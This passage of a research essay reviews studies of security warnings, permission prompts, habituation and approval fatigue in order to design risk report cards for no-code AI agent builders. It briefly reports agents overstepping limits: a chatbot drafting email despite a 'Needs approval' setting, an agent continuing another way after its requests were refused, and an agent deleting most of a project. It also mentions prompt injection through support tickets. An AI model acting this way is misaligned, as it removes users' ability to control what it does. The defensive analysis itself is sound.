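It's not clear why this group approved so much. People who chose "never" for a category got no questions about it, so those still being asked may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't fully explain the approvals, because about 60% of all unrequested actions went ahead, even counting those the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps having written a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but this can't be tested with Yan's data.

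Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A builder who feels in control of an agent's permissions may therefore misjudge how much those permissions restrict the agent.

The study has serious limits. It has a single author, and its participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation with no real money or messages at stake. Yan initially assigned people to groups at random, but later recruited 19 of the 35 people in the rules group directly into it. The 16 original participants in the rules group still blocked 25.0 points less than the original participants asked to approve each action (9.8 to 40.2). The three designs also differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. An unrequested action also isn't necessarily harmful, since 88% of the people asked to approve each action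 let the assistant call the airport.

"Ask" has a further problem when the agent is built for other people, because one of them may have to answer the question instead of the builder. If the help-desk builder makes the agent ask before sending email, a colleague handling a ticket has to judge each message and may not know what the agent can access. It would be better to let the agent read only the record of the customer who filed the ticket. Banning email to outside addresses wouldn't work, since the agent has to write to customers, and letting it reply only to whoever filed the ticket wouldn't be enough, because the attacker may have filed it. But a builder needs to understand the attack to think of limiting which records the agent can read.

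### How today's agents ask

Commercial agents rarely offer such precise rules. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. These agents often gave people a choice between frequent questions and automatic review by a language model, but people could barely see or control that review. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action its permissions covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions at all.

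A setting's label can also mislead. Claude's chatbot had a "Needs approval" option, but it created an email draft without asking when that option was selected. When Michael and Roesner asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The product may have changed since, but a scan shouldn't treat "Needs approval" as proof that a person will be asked.

Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let people change or revoke a permission after setting it. Permissions that can't be changed would suit builders badly, because they often add tools to an agent after setting its first permissions.

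In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

About three-quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a good reason to save interruptions for actions like these, particularly because attention falls with repeated prompts. One interviewee, who sometimes bypasses permissions altogether, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

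What people say they would refuse is a weaker guide. In the survey, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. But when the assistant in Yan's simulation asked to read private messages, participants approved 35% to 74% of the time, depending on the design. Yan's participants had no software background and nothing real to lose, so the comparison is rough. Still, a card's rules probably shouldn't rest only on a builder's stated preferences.

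### Where a builder meets the warning

Copilot Studio already showed warnings while people designed an agent and when they published it. In 2026 Microsoft added a dashboard that collects an agent's problems in one place.

When a warning appears at the moment of a change, the builder can easily see what caused it and undo the change at once. But the agent may be only half-built. Microsoft (2026) gives testing as one reason people turn off sign-in. If the help-desk builder turns it off before connecting any data, ignoring the warning is reasonable. The agent becomes dangerous later, when the builder connects the customer table, and that step triggers no warning. Microsoft also mentions that some tools use the builder's credentials by default, so there may be no change to trigger a warning.

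At the publish gate, the scan can check the whole agent. It can detect that a missing sign-in and a connection to customer records are dangerous together, even if each is acceptable in another agent. The builder also can't avoid the gate, and no outsider has used the agent yet. But by then the builder has finished the work and wants to release it. If the gate lists every minor finding, the builder can easily miss the serious one.

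The dashboard is useful for problems that appear after publication. Microsoft describes a summary on the agent's overview page that counts "Blocking", "Warning" and "Info" issues and marks the agent green when it has no "Blocking" or "Warning" issues. The builder clicks "Review" to see each issue and whether it affects the draft, the published version or both.

The dashboard is passive, and its details are behind a click. In Akhawe and Felt's study, people clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings. If a published agent becomes dangerous, the tool should message the agent's owner, who may have no reason to open the overview page. For an orphaned agent, the message would have to go to an administrator.

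### From warning about credentials to blocking

Microsoft already warns about builder credentials. According to a notice republished by itelio, it also plans to add a check that would prevent builders from sharing agents that rely on unsafe credentials, such as the builder's own. The check would apply while builders design, publish and share an agent, with a public preview scheduled for July 24, 2026.

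Microsoft's release plan schedules general release for September, with the usual caution that dates may change and features may never ship. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026), dated July 1, lists the feature as still in development, so it's safer to treat the change as a plan than as evidence that blocking works.

The plan is sensible because it targets the combination of builder credentials and sharing. A builder who tests an agent alone on their own account gives nobody extra access, and the danger begins when they share it. Microsoft is also adding a broader control that forbids builder credentials in all of an agent's tools. It is scheduled for August 25, according to a notice on itelio, but administrators have to switch it on. Another control, described in itelio's *Org-Wide Sharing Control for Agents Built in Copilot Studio lite*,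 lets administrators restrict who can share agents with the whole organization, which everyone can do by default. Under the release plan, the safe-sharing check applies automatically, so it would also protect organizations where no administrator has thought about the problem.

For the help-desk agent, the check could fix two problems at once. It would stop the builder from sharing the agent if the database connection runs on the support employee's account. The builder would have to switch the connection to each user's own credentials, which requires users to sign in. The check would not protect against a prompt injection in a support ticket.

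Deciding which credentials are unsafe may be difficult. The notice refers to credentials "not intended for reuse", which implies that some are meant to be reused. An organization might, for example, create a shared account that can only read the holiday calendar. If the check can't distinguish that account from an employee's personal one, it will block harmless agents.

### What a block costs

According to Akhawe and Felt, a browser blocks a page outright when an attack is certain, and shows a warning that people can dismiss when it might be a false alarm.

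The earlier example of 1,000 agents shows why certainty matters. With 5% of agents faulty, the scan flagged 45 faulty agents and 95 sound ones. Suppose half of builders heed a warning, whether or not it is right. Replacing the warning with a block would then stop about 23 more faulty agents and 48 more sound ones. With 30% of agents faulty, it would stop 135 more faulty agents and 35 more sound ones. The one-half figure is invented, but any other figure gives the same ratio of faulty to sound agents stopped, as long as builders heed true and false warnings equally often.

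Whether missing sign-in is a problem depends on what the agent is for, as with permission to email outsiders. Blocking every agent without sign-in would stop a shop's public question-and-answer agent, which could still run if the block covered only agents that can also reach internal customer records.

People also block actions they need. In Yan's study, the "never" rules that participants wrote themselves stopped 31 unrequested actions and 11 required ones, so about a quarter of the blocks interfered with the task. Rules from a vendor that doesn't know the agent's purpose could easily do worse.

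Blocks also encourage workarounds, sometimes by the agent itself. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the original limits.

A builder could do something similar. If the help-desk builder can't share the database connection, they might export the customer table to a spreadsheet and upload it as one of the agent's documents. The data would be just as exposed, but a check that covers only credentials would no longer flag it.

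Or the builder may give up. In a notice republished by itelio, Microsoft argues that showing restrictions early reduces "drop-off", meaning fewer builders abandon their projects. Copilot Studio now greys out forbidden tools and explains why they are unavailable, so builders learn about the restriction before spending days on a design that needs those tools. Microsoft gives no figures for drop-off, and they would be hard to interpret anyway because abandoning an agent that can't be made safe is a good outcome.

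Blocks can also cover only part of what an agent can do. Microsoft lets administrators limit how many people a builder can share an agent with, so a builder could test the help-desk agent with three colleagues without opening it to the whole company. Administrators can also allow risky web requests during development but block them in published agents.

Some agents will still need an exception to a block. If builders can grant their own exceptions, the block is only a warning with an extra click. A security administrator has less reason to rush the decision, but a slow review would push builders back towards workarounds. That risk is easier to justify for a rare and dangerous combination, such as an agent that anyone can open and that reads internal customer records. Sharing an agent with everyone in the company is more common and often harmless, so a warning is probably enough.

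## Why repeated warnings stop working

Builders usually publish an agent more than once. The help-desk builder might rewrite the instructions on Monday, add a document on Tuesday and correct a typo an hour later, and would see the sign-in warning at the publish gate each time. By the tenth time, the builder may click past it without reading it. This weaker response to a warning after repeated exposure is called habituation.

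### Failing to notice and deciding to ignore

People also ignore familiar warnings for reasons other than habituation. A builder may have read the warning, decided that an internal tool doesn't need sign-in, and seen no reason to reconsider. Or they may have learned that the scan raises false alarms. Whatever the reason, the builder clicks the same button, so a log of clicks can't show which explanation is right.

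Changing the message can help show whether a builder has stopped noticing a warning or is reading it and choosing not to act. Suppose the warning one day adds that the agent can now read customer records. A builder who reads the warning and decides each time has something new to weigh, but a habituated builder won't see the change. The builder who still reads the warning needs a better argument for heeding it, while the habituated one needs a reason to look again.

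*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that distinguishes people who install suspicious software without noticing its publisher from people who notice and install it anyway. The 2,277 participants thought they were reviewing online games. One game's site displayed a realistic installation window, which for about half of the participants named the software's publisher as "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary window, 53 of 87 people installed the suspicious software, and 44 of those 53 couldn't identify the publisher afterwards. When people had to type the publisher's name before installing, 31 of 96 installed the software, and only 8 of those 31 couldn't identify the publisher.

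Typing the name therefore prevented most of the inattention, and most of the people who still went ahead had noticed the odd spelling. Pilot participants who did the same often said their antivirus software made them feel safe, so more emphasis on the name would not have changed their minds.

### From the second viewing to the third week

People habituate to warnings almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply after the second viewing of a warning and kept falling with further viewings.

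That study covered a single session. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues scanned 15 people and tracked their eyes at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each. Forty different security warnings appeared four times each, and the other 100 images showed ordinary software. Some of the software images were new every day, so the researchers could distinguish habituation from tiredness.

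Both measures of attention fell over the week. People's eyes stopped on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the next day's repetitions. In the brain scans, the recovery was clear on the second, third and fourth days but not on the fifth.

Vance and colleagues conclude that habituation is automatic, so telling people to concentrate harder won't be enough to prevent it. That seems right about attention, but their participants lay in a scanner with nothing to install or refuse, so the study didn't test whether they would heed a warning. Someone can glance at a familiar warning and still respond correctly because they recognize it.

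In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment to find out whether behaviour changes too. They recruited 134 students and analysed data from the 102 who took part on at least 7 of the 15 weekdays. Each day the students visited an app store on their own Android phones, then installed and ranked three of the ten apps on offer. The researchers had built the store, but the students believed it was independent.

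Before each download, the store listed the app's permissions. The students had instructions to reject any app with permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They had to pass a quiz on these rules, and they knew they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps. They saw about five permission warnings a day, roughly a third of which contained a forbidden permission.

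At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the 55 students whose warning always looked the same rejected only 55%, while the 47 whose warning kept changing in appearance still rejected 76%.

In the study's statistical model, each warning that students had already seen lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by only about 2.7% if the design never changed, and about 1.2% if it did. But a typical student saw around 70 warnings. Students were also more likely to reject a risky app after a break of a day or more, although the evidence for this was borderline.

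The participants don't seem to have forgotten the rules. When the experiment ended, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. But they may have stopped taking the rules seriously because nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true of both groups, yet the group with changing warnings showed a much smaller drop in how often it heeded them. That is a good argument that habituation caused the 21-point gap between the groups at the end. It doesn't explain why the group with changing warnings also heeded them less over time, and some of that decline could have been deliberate.

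Builders are in a similar position to the students, since an exposed customer table usually causes no visible trouble for a while. They probably see fewer than five warnings a day, so the decline could take longer. But the students lost nothing by rejecting an app, because they could pick another from the list.

### What a change of appearance can do

The usual explanation for habituation is that the brain forms a model of something when a person first sees it, then compares later sightings with that model and responds less if they match. A warning that looks different doesn't match, so attention recovers. Researchers call warnings that keep changing their appearance "polymorphic".

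The designs can be simple. The five-day study used a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom, the four that had held attention best out of an earlier set of twelve. Just rotating through these four slowed habituation all week. The field experiment used 16 designs, and each student saw a new set of four every four days.

The benefit for attention was modest. Over the five days, the number of points where people's eyes stopped fell about a fifth more slowly for changing warnings than for fixed ones. Changing the warnings didn't improve how much attention recovered overnight. The effect on people's behavior in the field experiment was more impressive and is the better guide for designers.

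Changing how a warning looks won't help a builder understand the risk, persuade one who has considered the risk and accepted it, or make a false alarm true. On a report card, it could even do harm. Builders will reasonably take red to mean that a finding is serious, so if the card turns red at random, the colour stops meaning anything. A card that looks new at every publish also suggests that something has changed when nothing has. Vance and colleagues' advice after the five-day study avoids this problem. They recommend removing routine alerts and saving changes of appearance for important messages, or for new information in a familiar-looking warning.

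### Making people handle the important line

A more forceful approach is to block people from continuing until they deal with the key fact. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested this under heavy repetition in another experiment, with 872 people. Participants had five minutes to dismiss as many copies of a pop-up as they could by clicking "Yes". At first, one line of the pop-up showed how many they had dismissed. For most groups, that line changed after two and a half minutes to an instruction to click "No" and finish early.

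When the instruction first appeared, 14% of people with an ordinary window followed it, compared with 44% to 74% in the groups whose window delayed them or made them interact with the line. Making people retype the line worked best.

Putting the line in yellow on black had almost no effect, and 15% of that group responded immediately. The same colours had worked well in the installation experiment, where people saw them only once. People apparently stop noticing even bright highlighting, at least when it appears every time.

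In a follow-up experiment, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied the number of repetitions (*Harder to Ignore?*, 2014). With more repetition, the share of people who noticed the change in an ordinary window fell to about a third. There was no such decline with the two designs that made people interact with the line, one by retyping it and the other by swiping the mouse across it.

The swipe was less effective when other researchers repeated the experiment. In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) used the original software and compared their results with those from 2014. The table shows the share of people who followed the new instruction the first time they saw it.

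| Windows dismissed beforehand | Ordinary window, 2014 | Ordinary window, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Swiping worked better than the ordinary window every time, but in 2019 its effect weakened with repetition. Busse and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 1,236 people, some of whom earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each properly signed message they opened and lost all their earnings if they opened one from an unknown sender. The money reduced the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. Twenty repetitions at the start raised the share of wrong choices by 16 points with an ordinary window, but hardly at all with the swipe. There is fairly strong evidence that swiping helps people notice warnings, but mixed evidence that it resists habituation.

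Forcing designs also take time and can deter people from doing harmless things. Swiping still added three or four seconds after people had learned how. In a second experiment on realistic decisions, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to grant permissions to an online game. Having to retype the request reduced the share who granted a dangerous permission from 51% to 7%, but it also reduced the share who granted a harmless one from 57% to 23%. The groups that had to retype had only about 30 people each, but a builder who had to retype every finding would probably still publish less or look for a way round the card.

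### Ordinary notifications wear out warnings too

People can also become habituated to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues asked 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, people had to dismiss a notification reporting their score. A single security message appeared either after the first picture, before any notifications, or after the fifteenth, when people had dismissed 14 notifications.

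The people who had dismissed notifications paid less attention to the security message and were less likely to choose the safe option. The effect depended on how closely the message resembled the notifications. The researchers tested whether fatigue was the cause by showing some people a picture of a yellow duck instead, and found that it was not.

A 2025 follow-up, also called *The Fog of Warnings*, used two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It found that this effect is weaker when warnings look different from notifications or require a different response. Software companies, however, generally want their messages to look consistent. If a building tool uses the same pop-up for "Your changes are saved" and "Anyone with the link can read customer records", people become more likely to miss the second message each time they save a change.

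### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest recent test with an AI agent. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

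Habituation would produce this decline. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so repetition within the session can't be the main reason they missed it. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work or trusted the test environment. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

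The testers weren't working on their own projects, and approving the command had no consequences. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing most permission prompts with automatic checks. The result is still plausible, but the exact percentages may not apply to people guarding their own data or to builders who don't write code.

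Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but the two rates don't measure the same thing. Most permission requests are for safe, routine commands, so rejecting 3% could be about right. A plan covers a whole piece of work, and users can reject it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach. Researchers could compare the two fairly by putting the same danger in a plan and in a permission request, then counting how many people catch it in each.

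People who face too many requests may also stop reviewing them, either by approving everything blindly or by switching the prompts off. Researchers call this approval fatigue. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Failures of human review contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without asking, 31 involved a prompt that didn't make clear what the agent was about to do, and some involved both.

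Too many prompts can lead to habituation, but they can also lead users to switch prompts off, which is a deliberate decision. That decision may be sensible for someone who would otherwise answer hundreds of prompts in a session, but it removes the useful prompts along with the pointless ones. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

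These reports can't show how often approval fatigue causes harm, since people seldom post about sessions in which nothing went wrong. A report also usually can't establish that its author was tired of prompts. The 31 reports of uninformative prompts do show that paying attention isn't always enough. A prompt to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine however carefully someone reads it, because the dangerous code is inside the file.

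### A card that comes back at every publish

This evidence comes from students with phones, online workers and people who use coding agents, not from builders looking at report cards. It still gives some reason not to make the card a repetitive list.

The card could begin with what has changed. When the help-desk builder publishes for the seventh time, the card might show "New since version 6: this agent can email outside addresses" above the older findings. The pop-up experiments support this indirectly, because most people missed new text that appeared where old text had been. A coloured "New" label might work better than the yellow line did, since it would appear only when there was something new, but the experiments didn't test that. Zhong and colleagues built a similar display for coding agents. It holds back an agent's file changes, then lists what the agent added, altered, deleted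 or renamed. The display reduced interruptions on routine tasks, but they didn't measure whether people spot a harmful change in the list.

The card could also combine repeated findings into one line. If five connectors run on the builder's credentials, it can report one problem in five places. It can shorten findings that haven't changed since the last publish to "2 problems still open". Lovable already remembers which findings a builder has dismissed. The repetition experiments suggest that people stay more attentive when they see a warning fewer times, but none of them tested combining findings.

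Merging warnings into a less prominent line may lead a builder to think the problem is minor. Open findings should therefore still count towards the grade, and a dismissed finding should return in full if a change to the agent makes it worse. For example, the sign-in warning should return if a builder dismisses it and later connects the customer table.

Interruptions are best kept for serious findings, such as customer records that anyone with the link can reach. Notification research supports making these interruptions look and work differently from the tool's everyday messages. For the few worst findings, the builder might have to type "customer records" before publishing. Researchers have tested retyping on installation windows and permission requests, but not on publish gates, and it is best used rarely because it tends to put people off harmless actions too. If a builder has dismissed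 the same serious finding twice, a third identical interruption is unlikely to help, and blocking publication or having somebody else review the finding would make more sense.

A builder who publishes six times in an afternoon sees the card six times without a night for their attention to recover, so the card could stop interrupting on later publishes unless the findings change. Breaks longer than a day might restore more attention, but the five-day study didn't test them, and the field experiment didn't isolate their effect.

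A vendor could test most of these ideas by copying the experiments' method. It could recruit builders to publish a practice agent repeatedly, add one dangerous finding to the report card at a random point, and count how many builders fix the problem before publishing again. If the vendor also asked those who didn't fix it what was on the card, it would learn how many had missed the finding and how many had read it but published anyway.

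## Describing a risk so that a non-expert understands it

A builder can read a finding and still not know what is wrong. Microsoft, for example, uses the term "maker-provided credentials" for connectors that run on the builder's own account. The help-desk builder may not realize that they are the maker, or may think the finding means that somebody could steal their password. They might then change the password, which wouldn't affect who can query the customer table through the agent.

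### How novices and experts picture the same warning

In interviews published in 2011, researchers showed five computer warnings to 20 novices and 10 people with a background in computer security, and asked what a friend should do about each. One was a browser warning about a site's certificate, the digital document that confirms whose site it is. Sixteen of the novices said something incorrect about certificates. Some thought a certificate meant that a site was free of viruses, or that a computer's security was up to date.

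Mistakes like these can lead people to do the wrong thing. Six novices thought a bank's site must be safe because banks have good security, so the warning didn't worry them. The experts also expected banks to have good security, but they saw the warning as a sign that the site might not belong to the bank. The groups also differed on suspicious attachments. Experts preferred to save the file and scan it before opening it, while seven novices thought saving was riskier because the file would stay on the computer. These findings come from thirty interviews, so they don't show how common such beliefs are.

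People can also do the right thing for the wrong reason. *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) found that most of the 100 people in its laboratory study ignored identity warnings. In the team's survey, fewer than half of respondents could accurately explain such a warning in their own words. Some participants had the risk backwards and thought a real attack was less likely on a bank's site, yet participants overall were slightly more likely to heed the warning there than on a library's site.

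### What Chrome tried to explain

In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned Chrome's identity warning because they wanted people to know where the danger came from, which data were at risk and how likely a false alarm was. The danger is an attacker on the network between the person and the site, so it matters more whether the person trusts the network, such as an airport's wifi, than whether they trust the site. The data at risk are whatever the site holds about them, including anything already stored there. A false alarm is less likely on a bank's site, because banks seldom misconfigure their sites.

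The old warning had the heading "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and a paragraph about "security credentials". The new heading was "Your connection is not private", followed by one sentence explaining that attackers might be trying to steal information from the site, such as passwords, messages or credit cards. On a readability formula, the old text scored at an 11th-grade reading level and the new text at between sixth and seventh grade.

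The researchers tested the new text against the existing warnings from Chrome, Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari. They collected 7,537 responses from web users in the United States, who each answered a question to get past a paywall. All the texts appeared in the same plain layout.

Participants were asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email, which is the correct answer, or infect the computer with malware. With the new text, 49.2% answered correctly, compared with 37.7% for the old Chrome text, but guessing would give 50%. The older warnings had steered people towards the wrong answer, and the new one apparently stopped doing that without helping them learn the right one.

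The new text didn't help people work out which data were at risk. When the warning was about Bank of America's site, only 18% chose bank statements, the same as with the old Chrome text. Most chose "All of the above", which included documents on their own computer.

People thought a hacker was more likely to succeed if they ignored the warning while paying bills than while watching movies, whichever warning text they saw. Felt and colleagues took this as a sign that people can judge how likely a false alarm is. But it may only show that people expect hackers to be more interested in bank accounts.

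The researchers had followed the standard advice for writing warnings, which is to keep them short and simple and also to describe the risk specifically. These goals conflict, and the researchers chose brevity. They suggest that a longer or more technical text might have explained more. A report card can be specific in very few words, because a scan can look up which table an agent is connected to, whereas a browser can't detect what someone keeps on a site.

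### Safer choices without better understanding

The redesign also made the safe choice more prominent. The button for turning back was bright blue, while the link for continuing was dark grey text that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". In a month-long experiment in 2014, users of pre-release versions of Chrome saw one of four warnings.

| Text | Design | Warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|
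| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone made almost no difference, but adding the new design nearly doubled the share of warnings that people heeded. The experiment didn't test the old text with the new design, so it can't show whether the design would have worked as well without clearer wording. The researchers had expected yellow to do better than grey, but it did worse.

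When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of warnings heeded rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% about four months later. Some people may have turned back only because they didn't find the link to continue, although the Chrome team saw no complaints about this in its help forum. The researchers also couldn't distinguish real attacks from false alarms, so some of the extra people who turned back were probably avoiding harmless sites.

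An earlier experiment, *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014), used 130,754 warnings recorded in Chrome to test which parts of a warning's appearance matter. People clicked through 67.9% of Chrome's own warnings and 56.1% of warnings copied from Firefox. The rate for the Firefox copy was 55.9% without its picture of a person and 55.8% when restyled in Google's colours. Adding a picture of a police officer to Chrome's own warning resulted in a rate of 68.9%, and adding a picture of a criminal resulted in 66.5%. The Firefox copy also required an extra click, but 98% of people who made the first click made the second.

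The remaining possible explanations were the wording, the layout and the choice of default button. The 2015 result makes wording less likely, though Firefox's text differed from Chrome's new text. In a report card, a prominent button for the recommended fix is probably more effective than a frightening icon.

People can heed a browser warning reasonably well without understanding it, because they only have to leave the site. This works less well for builders, who go on changing their agents. Suppose the help-desk builder clicks a bright blue "Require sign-in" button without knowing why. Strangers can no longer use the agent, but the database connection may still run on the builder's account, and the builder has been given no reason to check it. A good layout can get the builder to click the right button, but the builder needs an explanation to make good decisions about later changes.

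### Warnings about something familiar

People may also understand a warning and not believe it. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) analysed 3.9 million Chrome malware warnings, very few of which were false alarms. People clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of those about new sites. On some days, they clicked through more than half of the warnings about familiar sites.

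To find out why, the researchers showed screenshots of warnings to Chrome users recruited online. In the basic version of the survey, 37% said they would continue to YouTube despite a malware warning, compared with 3% for an obscure blog. Across all versions, 34% thought the most likely result of continuing to YouTube was an infected computer, compared with 77% for the blog. One participant said, "I frequent youtube.com a lot and I have never gotten any malware". Others relied on their antivirus software or on owning a Mac.

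More information didn't help much. One version of the survey let people open pages with further details. For the YouTube warning, 16% did so, but they were just as likely to continue as everyone else. Several complained that the general security guide was too long or too vague.

Almuhimedi and colleagues recommend telling people that a trusted site is usually safe but has been temporarily compromised, which would fit what people already believe about the site. This explanation may not be enough, because Chrome's warning already included a sentence about sites that people had visited safely. The researchers couldn't tell whether people had missed that sentence or found it unconvincing.

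What other people say about a warning may also affect whether users heed it. In February 2013, problems with advertising networks twice set off malware warnings on popular sites. The first time, the advertising company called the warning a false alarm, and people clicked through 15% of warnings that day. The second time, five days later, news reports urged people to heed the warnings, and the rate was 8%. A note from a company's own security team could plausibly make a finding more believable, though two incidents can't establish that the public statements caused the difference.

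Builders may discount findings about their own agents in the same way, though nobody appears to have tested this. A builder has usually tried the agent many times and seen it give good answers, but those answers are no evidence about what strangers can do with it. Builders could also be more inclined to discount findings because they made the agent themselves.

Builders will sometimes be right to disagree with a finding, such as one that anyone can use a shop's public question-and-answer agent. When they're wrong, acknowledging what they know may help. A card could begin, "Your agent may be answering correctly, but the problem is who else can ask it questions."

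### Showing people their own data

A warning can also show people what they could lose. Harbach (2014), in *On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures*, modified the Android screen that listed an app's permissions before installation, adding examples of the user's own private information that the app could access. In a laboratory experiment and an online experiment, people paid more attention to the modified screen and made more privacy-conscious choices about which apps to install.

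The examples also caused negative feelings, which seem to be part of why they held people's attention. That is a reason to save them for serious findings, since builders alarmed by every minor problem might stop opening the card.

For the help-desk agent, the card could show one real customer record that the agent can reach. The builder's account can already open that record, so this reveals nothing new to the builder. But the tool shouldn't save the record in the card, because colleagues who see the card later may not have permission to see it. The effect might also be weaker than in Harbach's experiments, where people saw their own data, because a builder may care less about a stranger's address.

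### Rewriting "maker-provided credentials"

Builders also have to connect a setting with what it lets an agent do, and even people with security training find this difficult. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* describes students in cybersecurity courses who tended to trust a skill once its code looked clean. The instructors had made all the code harmless and put the risks in the skills' instructions and settings. One skill, which reminded students about coursework, contained the setting "persistence: true". One student wrote that, until a scanner pointed it out, they "did not connect" this setting with an agent that keeps running in the background.

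The instructors paired that setting with the question "Should this agent keep running after the session ends?", which someone can answer without knowing what "persistence" means. After the activity, six of the 11 students who answered the survey were more specific about the need to check an agent's behaviour as well as its code. But those 11 were volunteers from a group of 22, and the ratings measured their confidence, not their skill. The instructors' guidance may have helped as much as the scanner did. In class, some students used the scanner's finding to reconsider their decision about a skill, while others only reported it.

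Wen (2026) argues in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* that a skill's specification should count as a disclosure to users of what the skill can do. The same standard would suit a report card's findings. A finding such as "Maker-provided credentials" names a setting, but a builder also needs to know its consequences.

| What the builder needs to know | Answer for the help-desk agent |
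|---|---|
| Who can do something? | Anyone with the link, because sign-in is off |
| What can they do? | Look up records |
| Whose data can they reach? | Those of every customer the builder's account can see |
| How would they do it? | By asking the agent, which searches the database with the builder's account |
| What should the builder change? | Turn on sign-in and run the connection on each user's own account |

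The finding could then read:

> Anyone with this agent's link can look up your customers' records, because the agent searches the database using your account. To stop this, turn on sign-in and set the database connection to use each person's own account.

The first few words correct the builder's belief that the agent is only shared internally. "Using your account" explains why a stranger can see data they have no permission to see, even without stealing a password. The last sentence includes both changes because sign-in alone would leave the table open to colleagues.

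The wording should match the agent's other settings. If sign-in were on, "anyone with this agent's link" would be false, and the finding should refer to everyone who has access to the agent. If the connector could also edit the table, "look up" would understate the danger. The categories in Yan's study, such as deleting things or spending money, would be a reasonable starting point for describing what a connector can do.

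A scan will sometimes get these details wrong, but a specific mistake is easier to spot. If a warning mentions "customers' records" but the connection leads only to the holiday calendar, the builder will know at once that the finding is wrong, which they couldn't tell from a warning about "maker-provided credentials".

### Asking builders to predict what a stranger could do

A researcher can test whether builders understand a finding by asking them what would happen, as the Chrome survey did. For example, the researcher could show builders the help-desk agent and its card, then ask, "Someone outside the company gets this link. What could they do?" This is better than asking whether the finding is clear, because someone who mistakenly thinks it's about a stolen password may find it perfectly clear.

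Builders should answer in their own words before they see any options. In another of Harbach's studies, 210 people wrote down the risks they associated with using the internet, and later ticked the risks they knew from a list of 22. About three-quarters ticked at least 15, but nobody had written down more than eight of the risks they ticked. The gap partly reflects laziness, since writing takes more effort than ticking. Still, builders have no list in front of them when they choose an agent's settings, so testing them with one would overstate how well informed they are at that point.

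The researcher could then ask builders whether particular statements are true:

- A stranger with the link could read a customer's record.
- A stranger with the link could read the documents on the builder's laptop.
- If the builder turns on sign-in and changes nothing else, a colleague who isn't allowed to see the customer table could still read it through the agent.
- If the builder makes both recommended changes, someone could still plant instructions for the agent in a support ticket.

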